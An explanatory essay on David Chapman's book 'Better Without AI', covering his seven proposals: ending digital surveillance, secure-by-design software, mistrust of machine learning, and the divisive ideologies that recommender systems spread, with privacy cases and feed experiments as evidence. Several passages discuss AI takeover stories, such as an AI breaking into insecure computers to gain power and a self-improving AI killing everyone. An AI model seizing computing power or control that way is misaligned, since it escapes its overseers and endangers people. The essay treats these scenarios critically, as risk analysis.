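# David Chapman's practical proposals against AI risk in "Better Without AI"

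## What disasters does Chapman want to prevent, and what does he propose?

David Chapman's *Better without AI* (2023) is about disasters that artificial intelligence could cause in the near future and what people can do to prevent them. In *About my sites*, Chapman says he has a PhD in artificial intelligence from MIT and an undergraduate degree in mathematics, and that he founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. Most of his other writing is about meaning, rationality and Buddhism. The full text of the book is free online. Cloud Pattern Press published the paperback, which is a little over 200 pages long, on 29 December 2023. Matt Arnold narrates an audio edition that includes a brief summary of each section.

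The book has five chapters. Chapman first criticizes the idea of a special, "scary" kind of future AI, then describes disasters that existing systems could cause. In the third chapter, he proposes seven practical actions. He then argues that science and medicine can advance quickly without powerful AI, and ends by asking what sort of future people would like. Most current AI is built on neural networks, which are large sets of numbers adjusted during training. Chapman describes their faults in a technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*.

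### Between unfairness and extinction

Chapman begins with the two existing fields concerned with AI's dangers. People in AI ethics study how states and powerful companies use current systems to sort individuals unfairly, especially in ways that repeat old patterns of discrimination. People in AI safety study extreme scenarios in which some future technology kills everyone. Chapman thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the ethicists' concerns as too small or the safety researchers' concerns as too improbable, though he writes in his introduction that both are easy to dismiss. But he also thinks the two fields have left a wide gap between them, and that neither has proposed much that could plausibly work.

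Chapman wants to prevent what he ironically calls "moderate apocalypses", which are worse than ordinary disasters that kill "only a few million people" but fall short of human extinction. He sets the upper end at the worst wars and oppressions in history. He claims that such disasters are more consequential than the harms AI ethics deals with and more likely than the ones AI safety deals with.

Chapman argues that AI safety misses these disasters because confusion about future AI draws attention away from systems already in use. The field's scenarios usually involve a future AI that differs in kind from today's, but in *Fluidity*, the audio edition, he maintains that no one can explain clearly what would make it exceptionally dangerous in a way that current AI is not. He thinks the field's favourite question, "when will it happen?", is also a distraction, and a futile one as long as nobody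 has a coherent description of "it". AI ethics may well overlook harm to a society as a whole because it studies unfair treatment of individuals. To take an example that is not Chapman's, an auditor could find that a news feed treats every demographic group alike, but miss that it sets all of them against each other.

Chapman argues that moderate apocalypses are more likely because they require less. He tells a familiar extinction story in which an AI improves itself at enormous speed, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with nanomachines. He grants that nobody could stop such an AI, but points out how many assumptions the story makes. A disaster that needs only existing technology avoids those assumptions, which supports his claim, though it may depend on others.

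The security expert Bruce Schneier took a similar middle position. In his June 2023 blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained why he had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI even though he did not expect AI to cause extinction. He put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously without panic. He recommended Chapman only as "good on scary AI", which concerns Chapman's criticism of the extreme scenarios and does not mention the seven actions. Schneier also worried most about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world, whereas in Chapman's main scenario AI does harm through what people read and watch.

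### Power instead of intelligence

Writers on AI extinction risk generally assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would have overwhelming powers. Chapman complains that they rarely examine what those powers would be or how the AI would get them. They usually argue by analogy with chimpanzees. Humans are more powerful than chimpanzees, in ways chimpanzees cannot imagine, because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would be more powerful than us in ways we cannot imagine.

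Chapman replies that intelligence alone gave our ancestors rather little advantage. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence.

This reply doesn't rule out that intelligence was necessary, even if its benefits took a very long time to appear. Chimpanzees had the same stretch of time and accumulated nothing comparable. But Chapman needs only a weaker conclusion, that intelligence and power don't always go together and that power does the damage. Chapman writes, "Superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it grants superpowers."

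Chapman likewise argues that most of the scenarios would still pose a risk without "real" agency, the capacity to pursue goals of one's own. A system may do the kind of harm an agent would do, but by inhuman means. This is his answer to people who reject AI risk because they think machines cannot have real goals or intentions.

Chapman argues that AI is dangerous when it creates large, unchecked pools of power, meaning concentrations of the ability to affect the world. A person or a machine could exploit that power, and it matters little which. In a 2024 Goodreads review, Timon Ruban counted this among the book's best ideas, saying the power should worry you equally whether a mind-like AI or "your evil neighbor" uses it. Insecure computers are an example. In many stories of AI takeover, the AI breaks into other people's machines, which is possible only because breaking in is already easy,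 including for human criminals.

If power is the problem, people can start reducing that power today, without first settling whether machines have minds or when superintelligence will arrive. Chapman suggests that protecting against specific harms from specific, plausible powers may be the best strategy available.

However, this approach can protect only against powers that somebody has thought of. The chimpanzee analogy, whatever its faults, is about powers that nobody has thought of, so a list of plausible dangers won't reassure a committed believer in superintelligence about those.

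### The Mooglebook scenario

Chapman's main example is a pool of power that most readers touch every day. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, products or advertisements each person sees. "Mooglebook" is his invented name for the large technology companies that run such systems and sell advertising. (Brigitte Gemme, another Goodreads reviewer of Chapman, would prefer "Amooglebook", so as to include Amazon.)

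The scenario starts with Mooglebook, a company that earns more the longer people keep looking at what it shows them. Its engineers therefore build recommender systems to hold attention, and at this stage the systems work as the company intends. They work better with more data, which comes from digital surveillance, the routine recording of what people do online and where they go.

Recommender systems detect what holds people's attention. Political anger holds it well, so the systems show each person more of whatever provokes them. Chapman argues that this process creates viral ideologies without anyone intending it, and he calls them artificial ideologies. People adopt them and act on them, and political conflict grows. That conflict also holds attention well, so there is no obvious point at which the process would stop on its own.

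In the last stage, institutions fail. Chapman's introduction describes how that might look from inside. Governments take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders. Companies follow AI-guided strategies they cannot understand, university courses turn bizarre, and once-respected sources of information publish mysteriously persuasive nonsense. People who can no longer make sense of the world sink into helplessness or revolt against the machines, wrecking systems they depend on for survival. Chapman thinks this could lead to extinction but considers a catastrophe on the scale of the twentieth century's dictatorships, genocides and world wars more likely.

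Chapman (2023), in *Apocalypse now*, holds that current AI systems pose apocalyptic risks even if the technology develops no further. He describes the collapse of critical institutions as "not just likely, but well under way", and allows that it may already be too late to shut down the systems responsible. The audio edition's notes to this part of the book mention a fictional version of the danger, Scott Alexander's short story "Sort By Controversial", in which a program learns to write statements so divisive that they tear apart any group that discusses them.

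The early steps in this scenario are plausible because they are ordinary commercial practice. It is much harder to show that a great many angry users would lead to a failed state. When chavenet (2025) recommended the book on the discussion site MetaFilter, in *Moderate apocalypses*, a commenter called klangklangston challenged this last step, writing that the scenario relies on "an overly-online view of human behavior" and badly underestimates how adaptable people are. Chapman had also declined to think through how likely his disasters were.

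The complaint about likelihood is the strongest. Chapman says he tries to anticipate possible harms in as much detail as possible. Detail helps people design countermeasures, but each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen as described, and readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a probable one. On human adaptability, klangklangston relies on assertion as much as Chapman does and offers no more evidence.

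### The seven actions

The third chapter turns from danger to remedy. In the order of the book, the actions are:

1. End digital surveillance: eliminate the databases of personal information that companies gather online, since these are a main resource for harmful AI.
2. Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity: design security into computer systems from the start, and require it, so that neither people nor AI systems can easily take them over.
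3. Mistrust machine learning: treat software that engineers build by fitting it to data, instead of writing its rules by hand, as incurably unreliable, and avoid, regulate and replace it.
4. Fight DOOM AI with SCIENCE! and ENGINEERING!! (the capitals are Chapman's): do the neglected research that would explain the specific risks of current systems and lead to safer ones.
5. Spurn artificial ideology: resist the viral ideologies that recommender systems create, before they bring about social collapse.
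6. Recognize that AI is probably net harmful: accept that present and near-future systems do more harm than good, and shut them down.
7. Create a negative public image for AI: spoil the favourable publicity that Chapman suspects the advertising industry is after when it pays for AI research.

Chapman doesn't guarantee that any of these measures will work. He presents them as complementary, and the Mooglebook scenario shows fairly clearly how they fit together. Recommender systems use data from surveillance, engineers build them with machine learning, they produce artificial ideology, and advertising pays for them. Carrying out only two or three of the seven measures would still weaken this process. Cybersecurity is somewhat different because it mainly guards against an intruder seizing control of computers. That threat is closer to what AI safety researchers fear, and they could support the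 measure without accepting Chapman's views on recommender systems.

He also assigns different actions, and different parts of the same action, to the general public, technology workers, AI professionals, organisations concerned with AI risk, funders and governments. The links in Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023) illustrate the range. An individual can install an ad blocker, which the FBI recommends as a defence against criminals. A voter can use the campaign pages of the Electronic Frontier Foundation or European Digital Rights. A regulator can sue, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it accused the company Kochava of selling data that tracked people to reproductive health clinics and places of worship.

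Two of the actions seem to conflict at first. In the fourth, Chapman calls for research that leads to safer technology. In the sixth, he tells people to shut down current systems rather than wait in the hope that someone can make them safe. The two are consistent if the safer technology is mostly a different technology. *Gradient Dissent* supports that reading, because in it he calls for replacing neural networks with better alternatives. The research would then be meant to show exactly what is wrong with current systems and to build their successors.

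### Is all of this AI?

Another MetaFilter commenter, Anonymous Function, had a more basic objection. This reader agreed that the wide adoption of AI is doing harm and accepted much of Chapman's argument, but found the book "a very strange read" because it treats a shop's product suggestions as the work of dangerous "recommender AI" and includes web advertising, corporate conduct and various social ills under AI. Anonymous Function also guessed that Chapman was angry because neural networks had become popular instead of whatever he worked on in the 1980s, but this remark about motive can be left aside.

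The objection is weak for recommender systems, because the large ones are products of machine learning and count as AI in any ordinary technical sense. It is stronger for corporate conduct, since a company's decision to sell advertising is not artificial intelligence. Chapman's account of power provides an answer here. If the danger lies in a pool of power that people or machines might exploit, then the software, the data and the company that profits from them belong in one analysis, even though the company consists of people.

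That justifies the breadth of the analysis, but it doesn't show that "AI" is the right name for the target. Molesome, a third commenter under chavenet's post, asked whether the fuel for the whole apocalypse was just data collected for advertising, which would make capitalism the root evil. Even someone who doesn't blame capitalism could support ending digital surveillance purely for privacy, with no view about AI.

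What gets called AI matters much more for the last two actions, because they target AI as such. Chapman thinks narrow systems, specialised for particular technical tasks, are probably useful and safe, and he wants people to build them. A campaign that discredited everything called AI could hurt those systems too, while an advertising company could carry on much as before by dropping the word from its publicity.

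## Can surveillance and the ideologies spread by recommender systems be stopped?

Two of Chapman's seven actions target recommender systems directly. Ending digital surveillance would take away the personal data they run on. Spurning artificial ideology would leave fewer people believing and acting on what they spread.

Chapman argues against surveillance on the grounds that databases of personal information are, in Fluidity's summary, "a main resource for harmful AI". If this is right, eliminating them would reduce several major risks at once. Nobody would have to predict which AI system will do the damage or who will control it, since every such system would lose the same resource.

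The argument fits advertising and news feeds well. An advertising system uses a person's history to estimate how likely they are to click on each advertisement, and a feed makes much the same estimate for posts and videos. Without that history, both would have to use cruder methods, such as showing everyone whatever is popular. Feeds would probably become less absorbing, but they might not become much calmer, because angry posts can be popular too.

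### What can individuals block?

Chapman considers both technical and political approaches feasible. The technical approach starts with tracker blockers. An ordinary web page contains code from advertising companies. When the page loads, the browser contacts those companies, which record the visit and can recognize the same browser on thousands of other sites. A blocker prevents this contact. Fluidity's notes also link to security guides for ordinary users, including Consumer Reports' Security Planner and Privacy Guides.

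Blockers hinder companies that track people from site to site, but they do little to stop a site from recording what people do on it. When someone watches a video in a platform's own app, the platform gets an exact record of how long they watched, which is the most important data for its recommender system. Blockers therefore hurt Mooglebook's advertising business more than its feeds.

Reducing the data may also help less than eliminating it. An opinion piece in Digital Journal describes an Australian study in which language models inferred people's personal traits and political preferences from short browsing sessions. The researchers put the cost at 1/200 of what human analysts would charge. If a short session is enough, someone who blocks most trackers may still be easy to profile. This strengthens Chapman's case for getting rid of the databases, which individuals can't do alone.

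### Privacy law and the Kochava case

An early reviewer in an online forum saw Chapman's approach as a form of consumer protection. On this reading, governments would tighten the rules on collecting data and treat AI-generated content as a hazard to consumers, like a carcinogen in a product. The reviewer found the approach promising because consumer protection is an established field that has succeeded before, and people can work in it without the skills that theoretical AI safety research requires.

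The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried this approach against Kochava, a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal information). Fluidity's notes link to the case. Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reports that the FTC alleged Kochava connected names, email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers with precise records of where people went. The records came from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, according to *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*, an alert from the law firm White & Case.

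The FTC sued Kochava in 2022. A federal court in Idaho dismissed the complaint in May 2023 but let the agency amend it, and in February 2024 allowed the amended version to proceed, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026). On 4 May 2026 the two sides filed a proposed settlement that would ban Kochava and a subsidiary from selling or sharing location data tied to sensitive places such as medical facilities, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. The companies could still share this data if they dealt with the person directly, had the person's express consent and used the data for a service the person had requested.

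The 2024 ruling may matter more than the settlement. US law lets the FTC act against a business practice as "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Kochava argued that none of the FTC's examples of harm involved its own data. The judge replied that likely harm was enough, and accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury. The ruling only let the case go forward, but it gives other regulators an argument they can use without waiting for a new privacy law.

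In Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, former federal consumer-protection officials Stephanie Nguyen, Robin Moore and Seth Frotman welcome the settlement but find serious gaps in it. In 2024 the FTC had banned another broker, X-Mode Social, from using or selling sensitive location data, but the Kochava order doesn't ban use. It requires a schedule for deleting data, but doesn't tie the schedule to any business need or explicitly forbid keeping data indefinitely. It also leaves out some places that the X-Mode order covered, including union offices and prisons.

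This is a small victory compared with what Chapman proposes. He wants to eliminate the databases, and after nearly four years of litigation Kochava could keep using its own. The former officials' recommendations come closer to his. They want states to ask whether companies need to collect certain data, and to investigate all precise location data, not just data from a list of sensitive places. They point out that a stalker can work out a victim's routine from a week of visits to coffee shops.

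Other recent American enforcement was mixed. *Location data*, Bode, Cushing and Masnick's running coverage on the site Techdirt, reports that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in June 2026 for the Federal Communications Commission, which had tried to fine AT&T and Verizon over the sale of access to customers' locations. The FTC, however, withdrew a policy requiring health apps to warn users when their medical data leaked, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking* reports that FedEx agreed to pay California's privacy agency nearly $3 million for sharing website visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors. FedEx takes in more than $80 billion a year, so the fine itself will hardly deter it.

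California also has the closest thing to Chapman's proposal. Since January 2026, the state's Delete Act has let residents send a single request for every registered data broker to delete their personal information. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August. The law requires brokers to delete data they already hold, but only for people who ask, and it doesn't cover the data Google or Meta collects from its own users.

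Since 2018, the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has required companies there to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing anyone's personal data. A later law, the Digital Services Act, forbids platforms from profiling children to target advertisements at them, and requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for personalized advertising. But that November the Commission proposed loosening parts of the privacy law, partly to make it easier to train AI on personal data.

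Europe's experience supports Chapman's claim that political action is feasible, at least for passing strong laws. But Meta and Google still run personalized advertising there, which suggests that such laws won't soon eliminate the databases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the groups Chapman's readers can support, is still asking for comparable legislation in the United States. On its AI page, EFF calls for a comprehensive privacy law covering all corporate surveillance, and for an end to the loophole that lets government agencies obtain personal data through brokers. Brigitte Gemme wrote in her Goodreads review of Chapman that she liked having words for her concerns but wasn't hopeful that a movement would take up his proposals.

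### Do language models need surveillance?

Chapman's argument is weaker for the language models behind chatbots. These models learn mostly from text that people have published, so companies could stop tracking people, including which shops they visit, and still train the models on the public web.

But public material contains plenty of personal information. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) examines models including Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and the image generator Midjourney, and describes systems that depend on billions of public posts and images. MIT Technology Review's *AI training data set contains millions of personal records, researchers find* (2025) reports that one of the largest open collections for training image generators probably includes millions of pictures of passports, credit cards and birth certificates. A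 ban on tracking would not have stopped this, because people or organizations had already put the documents online. Preventing it would take a rule about scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

The connection between language models and surveillance is stronger in the other direction, because the models make existing databases more dangerous. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. Surveillance records where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while spying also captures what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but people still had to listen to the conversations. Language models can now summarize and sort conversations in bulk, which makes mass spying cheap too. A government could now make use of a billion recorded calls, which it couldn't have done in 2015.

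Chatbots also collect a kind of data that advertisers never had. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that people write more to a chatbot than to a search engine and are "starting to bare their souls" (quoted in Rude Vulture's *DuckDuckGo founder*). Weinberg sells privacy and so has an interest in saying this, but a long conversation about a failing marriage surely reveals more than a search for divorce lawyers.

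In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them, though not in the European Union. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. A chatbot company that earns its money from advertising has the same motive as Mooglebook to hold users' attention, and it has a much more intimate record of each user. Tracker blockers don't help, because users type everything directly to the company.

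AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's own device, create a further problem. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but an agent that can read the screen can read the message once it arrives. In *AI Snitches*, the campaign group Fight for the Future is petitioning six companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, to keep agents away from messages in the encrypted app Signal. So language models have made Chapman's proposal more urgent, although it wouldn't have stopped anyone from building them.

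### How could a feed produce an ideology?

Chapman's other action concerns the ideologies that recommender systems spread. He claims the systems create these ideologies unintentionally, and a simple process of selection could explain how. Suppose thousands of people complain online about a new school policy, each in slightly different words. The system shows each complaint to a few users, then shows the ones that hold their attention to more people. If an angry version gains 10% on a mild one in every round, it will be about 117 times as common after fifty rounds. People who want an audience see what spreads and write more of it, which gives the system new versions to select from.

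So far this produces only anger, whereas an ideology is a set of shared beliefs. Recommender systems can produce those too, because many of them show people what others with similar viewing histories have looked at. If some of the angry parents also linger on posts about vaccines, the system will start showing vaccine posts to the other parents. Beliefs with no logical connection then spread together, and the people who hold them begin to recognize each other as a group. The engineers didn't choose this combination of beliefs and quite possibly don't know about it.

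According to Fluidity's summary, Chapman fears that such ideologies "may cause social collapse if not tackled head-on". Timon Ruban, another Goodreads reviewer, explained that they could damage the shared myths that important institutions depend on. For example, a court can settle a dispute only if the losing side doesn't see it as a weapon of the other side. If followers of rival ideologies all believe that the courts belong to the enemy, judges can still issue rulings, but those rulings will no longer settle disputes.

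The commenter klangklangston, cited earlier for the complaint that Chapman has an "overly-online" view of people, also wrote under chavenet's post that Chapman's ideas about ideology and political institutions rest on a deterministic view of human behaviour that history hasn't supported. People argue with what they see, ignore it or get bored, rather than simply adopting it. Researchers can measure how much a feed influences people, and several teams have tried.

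### Experiments on real feeds

There is good evidence that ranking posts for attention favours hostility. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured emotional posts that attacked the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose to the chronological ones.

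It is less clear that the hostility changes anyone's politics. Academics worked with Meta on a set of large experiments around the 2020 US election. In one of these, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram, and moved a random group of them to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, didn't measurably change.

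Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users. They cut the content some users saw from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third, and found no measurable effect on polarization compared with the rest. Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so even the ordinary feed may have contained less of it than usual. Still, the results count against any simple theory in which the feed controls what people think.

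Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 US election campaign. They didn't need X's permission because they used a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and for ten days the extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer hostile posts and colder with more. The researchers compared this to about three years of ordinary change in the United States.

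In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions. They became nearly five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching in either direction did not significantly change how much users disliked the other party.

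Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may help explain why the 2020 studies found so little. Researchers who turn off an algorithm after years of use are measuring the effect of stopping it, which can be quite different from the effect of starting it.

These effects are real but modest, and none of the experiments tests Chapman's full claim. The experiments measure shifts along the existing divide between Democrats and Republicans, whereas he is worried about new ideologies. They also change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If recommender systems have changed what politicians say and what newspapers cover, those changes affect both groups of participants, so comparing the groups can't detect them. Multiplying a ten-day effect by the number of ten-day periods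 in a decade would also be wrong, because the effect might build up or fade, or people might adapt, as klangklangston expects.

A simulation suggests that recommender algorithms may not be the main cause of polarization on social media. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a small social network of language models that posted, shared and followed one another. Even without a recommender system, the models sorted themselves into like-minded groups, and the most extreme voices gained the most attention. The blog post *Signal Boost Autumn 2025* (2025) presents such a result under the heading "we just suck" and recounts how it pained a friend of the blogger who had blamed the algorithms. But language models learned how to behave on social media from people whose feeds were already ranked by algorithms, so they may have reproduced the habits that Chapman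 blames on recommender systems.

### Resisting artificial ideology

Fluidity's summary includes the line "You can resist." The X experiment suggests that switching to a chronological feed isn't enough, and that people should also unfollow the accounts the algorithm led them to. Leaving altogether has a stronger effect. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections became less polarized in their views on policy, but also knew less about the news.

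Platforms could also keep their recommender systems and change what they reward. Fluidity's notes to Chapman's chapter on existing dangers recommend an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an introduction to "recommender alignment", the problem of making these systems serve people's interests. The Piccardi experiment is encouraging because a different ranking did reduce hostility. However, it used a language model to find the hostile posts, so this remedy would mean more AI reading what people write. Companies would also have to accept any resulting drop in the time people spend on their platforms.

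An employer might resist by not letting social media feeds decide its priorities. A company facing an online outcry could wait a week and ask its own customers before changing a policy. But some outcries are justified, and a belief doesn't become false because an algorithm helped to spread it, so the wait is useful only if somebody uses it to find out whether the complaint is true. Klangklangston suspected that Chapman's hostility to ideology appeals to people who like to think they are above politics. A manager like that could dismiss a real complaint about pay or safety as artificial ideology.

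## Why does Chapman want secure computers and less machine learning?

Three of the seven actions are about how engineers build software. Chapman wants computers that are secure by design, far less machine learning, and research into what current AI systems are doing. In each case he asks engineers to understand a system before other people have to depend on it.

### Insecure computers as a source of power

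Many stories of AI takeover depend on the AI breaking into other people's computers, and Chapman (2023) considers nearly all systems "radically insecure". Schneier worries about "class breaks", in which one flaw opens every system of the same kind. A flaw in a popular operating system, for example, is present in hundreds of millions of machines. An AI that got into them would have computing power its developers never gave it, and switching off one data centre would not stop it.

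Human attackers would gain the same power. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the limited number of attacks on critical infrastructure to the restraint of the governments able to carry them out, and warns that AI may soon give unaccountable groups that ability. Securing computers therefore makes sense even to someone who finds rogue AI far-fetched.

Most security work today consists of finding flaws in released programs and patching them. Customers often install the patches months late, and meanwhile programmers add new code with new flaws. In *Cybersecurity's Original Sin Executive Summary*, Virginia Tech's long-serving security chief, who writes as vtrandy, reviews a 2001 list of the ten most common security mistakes and judges that nine remain largely unsolved.

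Intrinsic cybersecurity would prevent flaws rather than fix them after they are found. Safer programming languages are a modest version already in use. Older languages such as C let a program read or write memory outside the area set aside for it, which causes many serious flaws. Newer languages such as Rust reject most code of this kind before it runs. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers moved new code to safer languages.

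### What does a proof of security cost?

Formal verification is much more demanding because it requires a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its written specification. The best-known example, though not one Chapman gives, is the seL4 kernel. As the core of an operating system, a kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.

In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C that took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Verifying it took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of the program. Testing had found 16 defects, and verification found another 144.

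The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines. At seL4's rate, proving it correct would take about 92,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel like theirs to need only six person-years of proof, but even at that rate Linux would need about 28,000. It would surely take longer in practice, because nobody wrote Linux with a proof in mind.

A small kernel that has been proved correct can protect a large system. In a US defence research project, engineers put the seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of the software that ran its camera. The attackers couldn't reach the flight controls from there. The engineers didn't have to prove the camera software correct, because the kernel isolated it.

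In 2009, the proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that 600 lines of low-level code contained no mistakes. It also can't cover a requirement missing from the specification.

Language models could make such proofs much less work to write. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out that a model's tendency to make things up does little harm here, because a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step and the model can try again until one passes. The mathematics is no longer an obvious obstacle, since Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024, with proofs in the checking language Lean. Proofs about software are usually shallower than that but longer and more tedious, which makes them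 well suited to a model.

Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part. A sorting program's specification takes a few lines, but for a hospital's records system, someone must decide who may see which records, both normally and in an emergency, and a checker can't verify that those decisions are good.

### Why require it by law?

Chapman wants a mandate as well as research because companies have little incentive to take security seriously. Customers can't tell whether a program is secure, so a company that takes an extra year to make its program secure may lose them to one that doesn't. When an insecure program fails, its customers suffer most of the damage. Research alone doesn't change this. The code and proofs of seL4 have been free to use since 2014, but most computers still run kernels that nobody has proved correct.

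Many security experts share this diagnosis. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, writes in *The End of Cybersecurity* that the United States has a software quality problem, and that the security industry exists largely to compensate for it. The podcast *Mitigating Cyber Risk with Secure by Design* (2025) presents a paper, co-written by Greg Touhill of the Software Engineering Institute, that blames market forces and calls for an initial industry standard. vtrandy notes that software licences also shield companies from liability for insecure products.

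There is less agreement about the remedy. Slashdot's *Is There a Lack of Market Incentives for Cybersecurity?* quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who doubts that anyone knows how to build secure information systems, even 75 years into the computer age. If he is right, developers could not yet comply with a law that required fully secure software. Schneier (2023), in *What Will It Take?*, agrees that security won't improve until the economic incentives change. But he asks whether people can build a secure network out of insecure parts, while Chapman wants the parts themselves to be secure.

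An essay in Communications of the ACM opposes legal liability altogether, on the grounds that all software is defective and members of Congress are the wrong people to decide how much imperfection is acceptable. This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against liability, since courts already decide whether cars and medicines are acceptably safe without expecting perfection.

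Governments have begun to act. In 2023 the US national cybersecurity strategy proposed moving responsibility from users to software makers, as Eugenia Lostri explains on a Lawfare podcast, but the strategy doesn't bind companies. Since April 2024, Britain has banned makers of connected consumer devices from shipping them all with the same default password.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, goes furthest. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw after learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must design products with security in mind, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU directive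 treats software as a product for which makers can be liable, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Part of the mandate Chapman argues for has therefore become law, though not because of his book. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require proofs or safer programming languages, and most manufacturers can assess their own products. Much of the Act requires companies to find and patch flaws more diligently, which is the cycle that intrinsic security is supposed to replace.

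### What happens when AI finds the flaws?

That cycle is now under much more pressure than when Chapman wrote. In *348 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* (2026), a page of his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who predicted in April 2026 that AI agents would soon do much, perhaps most, of the important work of finding vulnerabilities. Agents can draw on knowledge of a great deal of existing code, can test whether an attempt succeeds, and don't get bored. That month Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected partners, a restriction Willison thought necessary.

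The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that little time remains to fix weak American defences. According to most assessments it cites, China already has comparable models or will have them within about a year.

Defenders can use the same models, and a company that searches its code before release may remove flaws that would have lasted for decades. This could make patching work better than Chapman expected. But AI speeds up finding flaws much more than installing fixes. A hospital can't restart its scanners whenever a patch arrives, and many cheap devices never receive one, so for these machines it is much better to prevent flaws than to find them quickly.

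Some weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than the code. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, as a possible standard. SIKE had advanced through three rounds of the agency's review when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2022), that they could break it within about an hour on a single processor core.

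Formal verification doesn't protect against a weakness like this. Engineers can prove that a program carries out an encryption algorithm exactly as specified, and browsers such as Firefox already include code verified this way. But if the algorithm itself is weak, the program is insecure even though the proof is valid. Even a system with intrinsic security will therefore sometimes need a patch, so designers also need to make algorithms easy to replace.

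### The case against neural networks

Chapman thinks machine learning has a deeper problem than ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a wrong answer in ordinary software to a particular line and correct it, but a neural network has no such lines. During training, backpropagation calculates how each of the network's numbers contributed to the error on an example, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. After enough examples the network performs well, but nobody has written down how it does so. If it makes a mistake, engineers generally train it further and hope that nothing else gets worse.

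In *Gradient Dissent*, Chapman (2024) calls neural networks "poorly understood, unfixably unreliable, deceptive, data hungry". He especially objects to people using them without adequate safeguards where they do harm. He thinks even the name misleads people. He uses "backpropaganda" for ways of talking that make a faulty technology seem respectable, including the comparison with brains.

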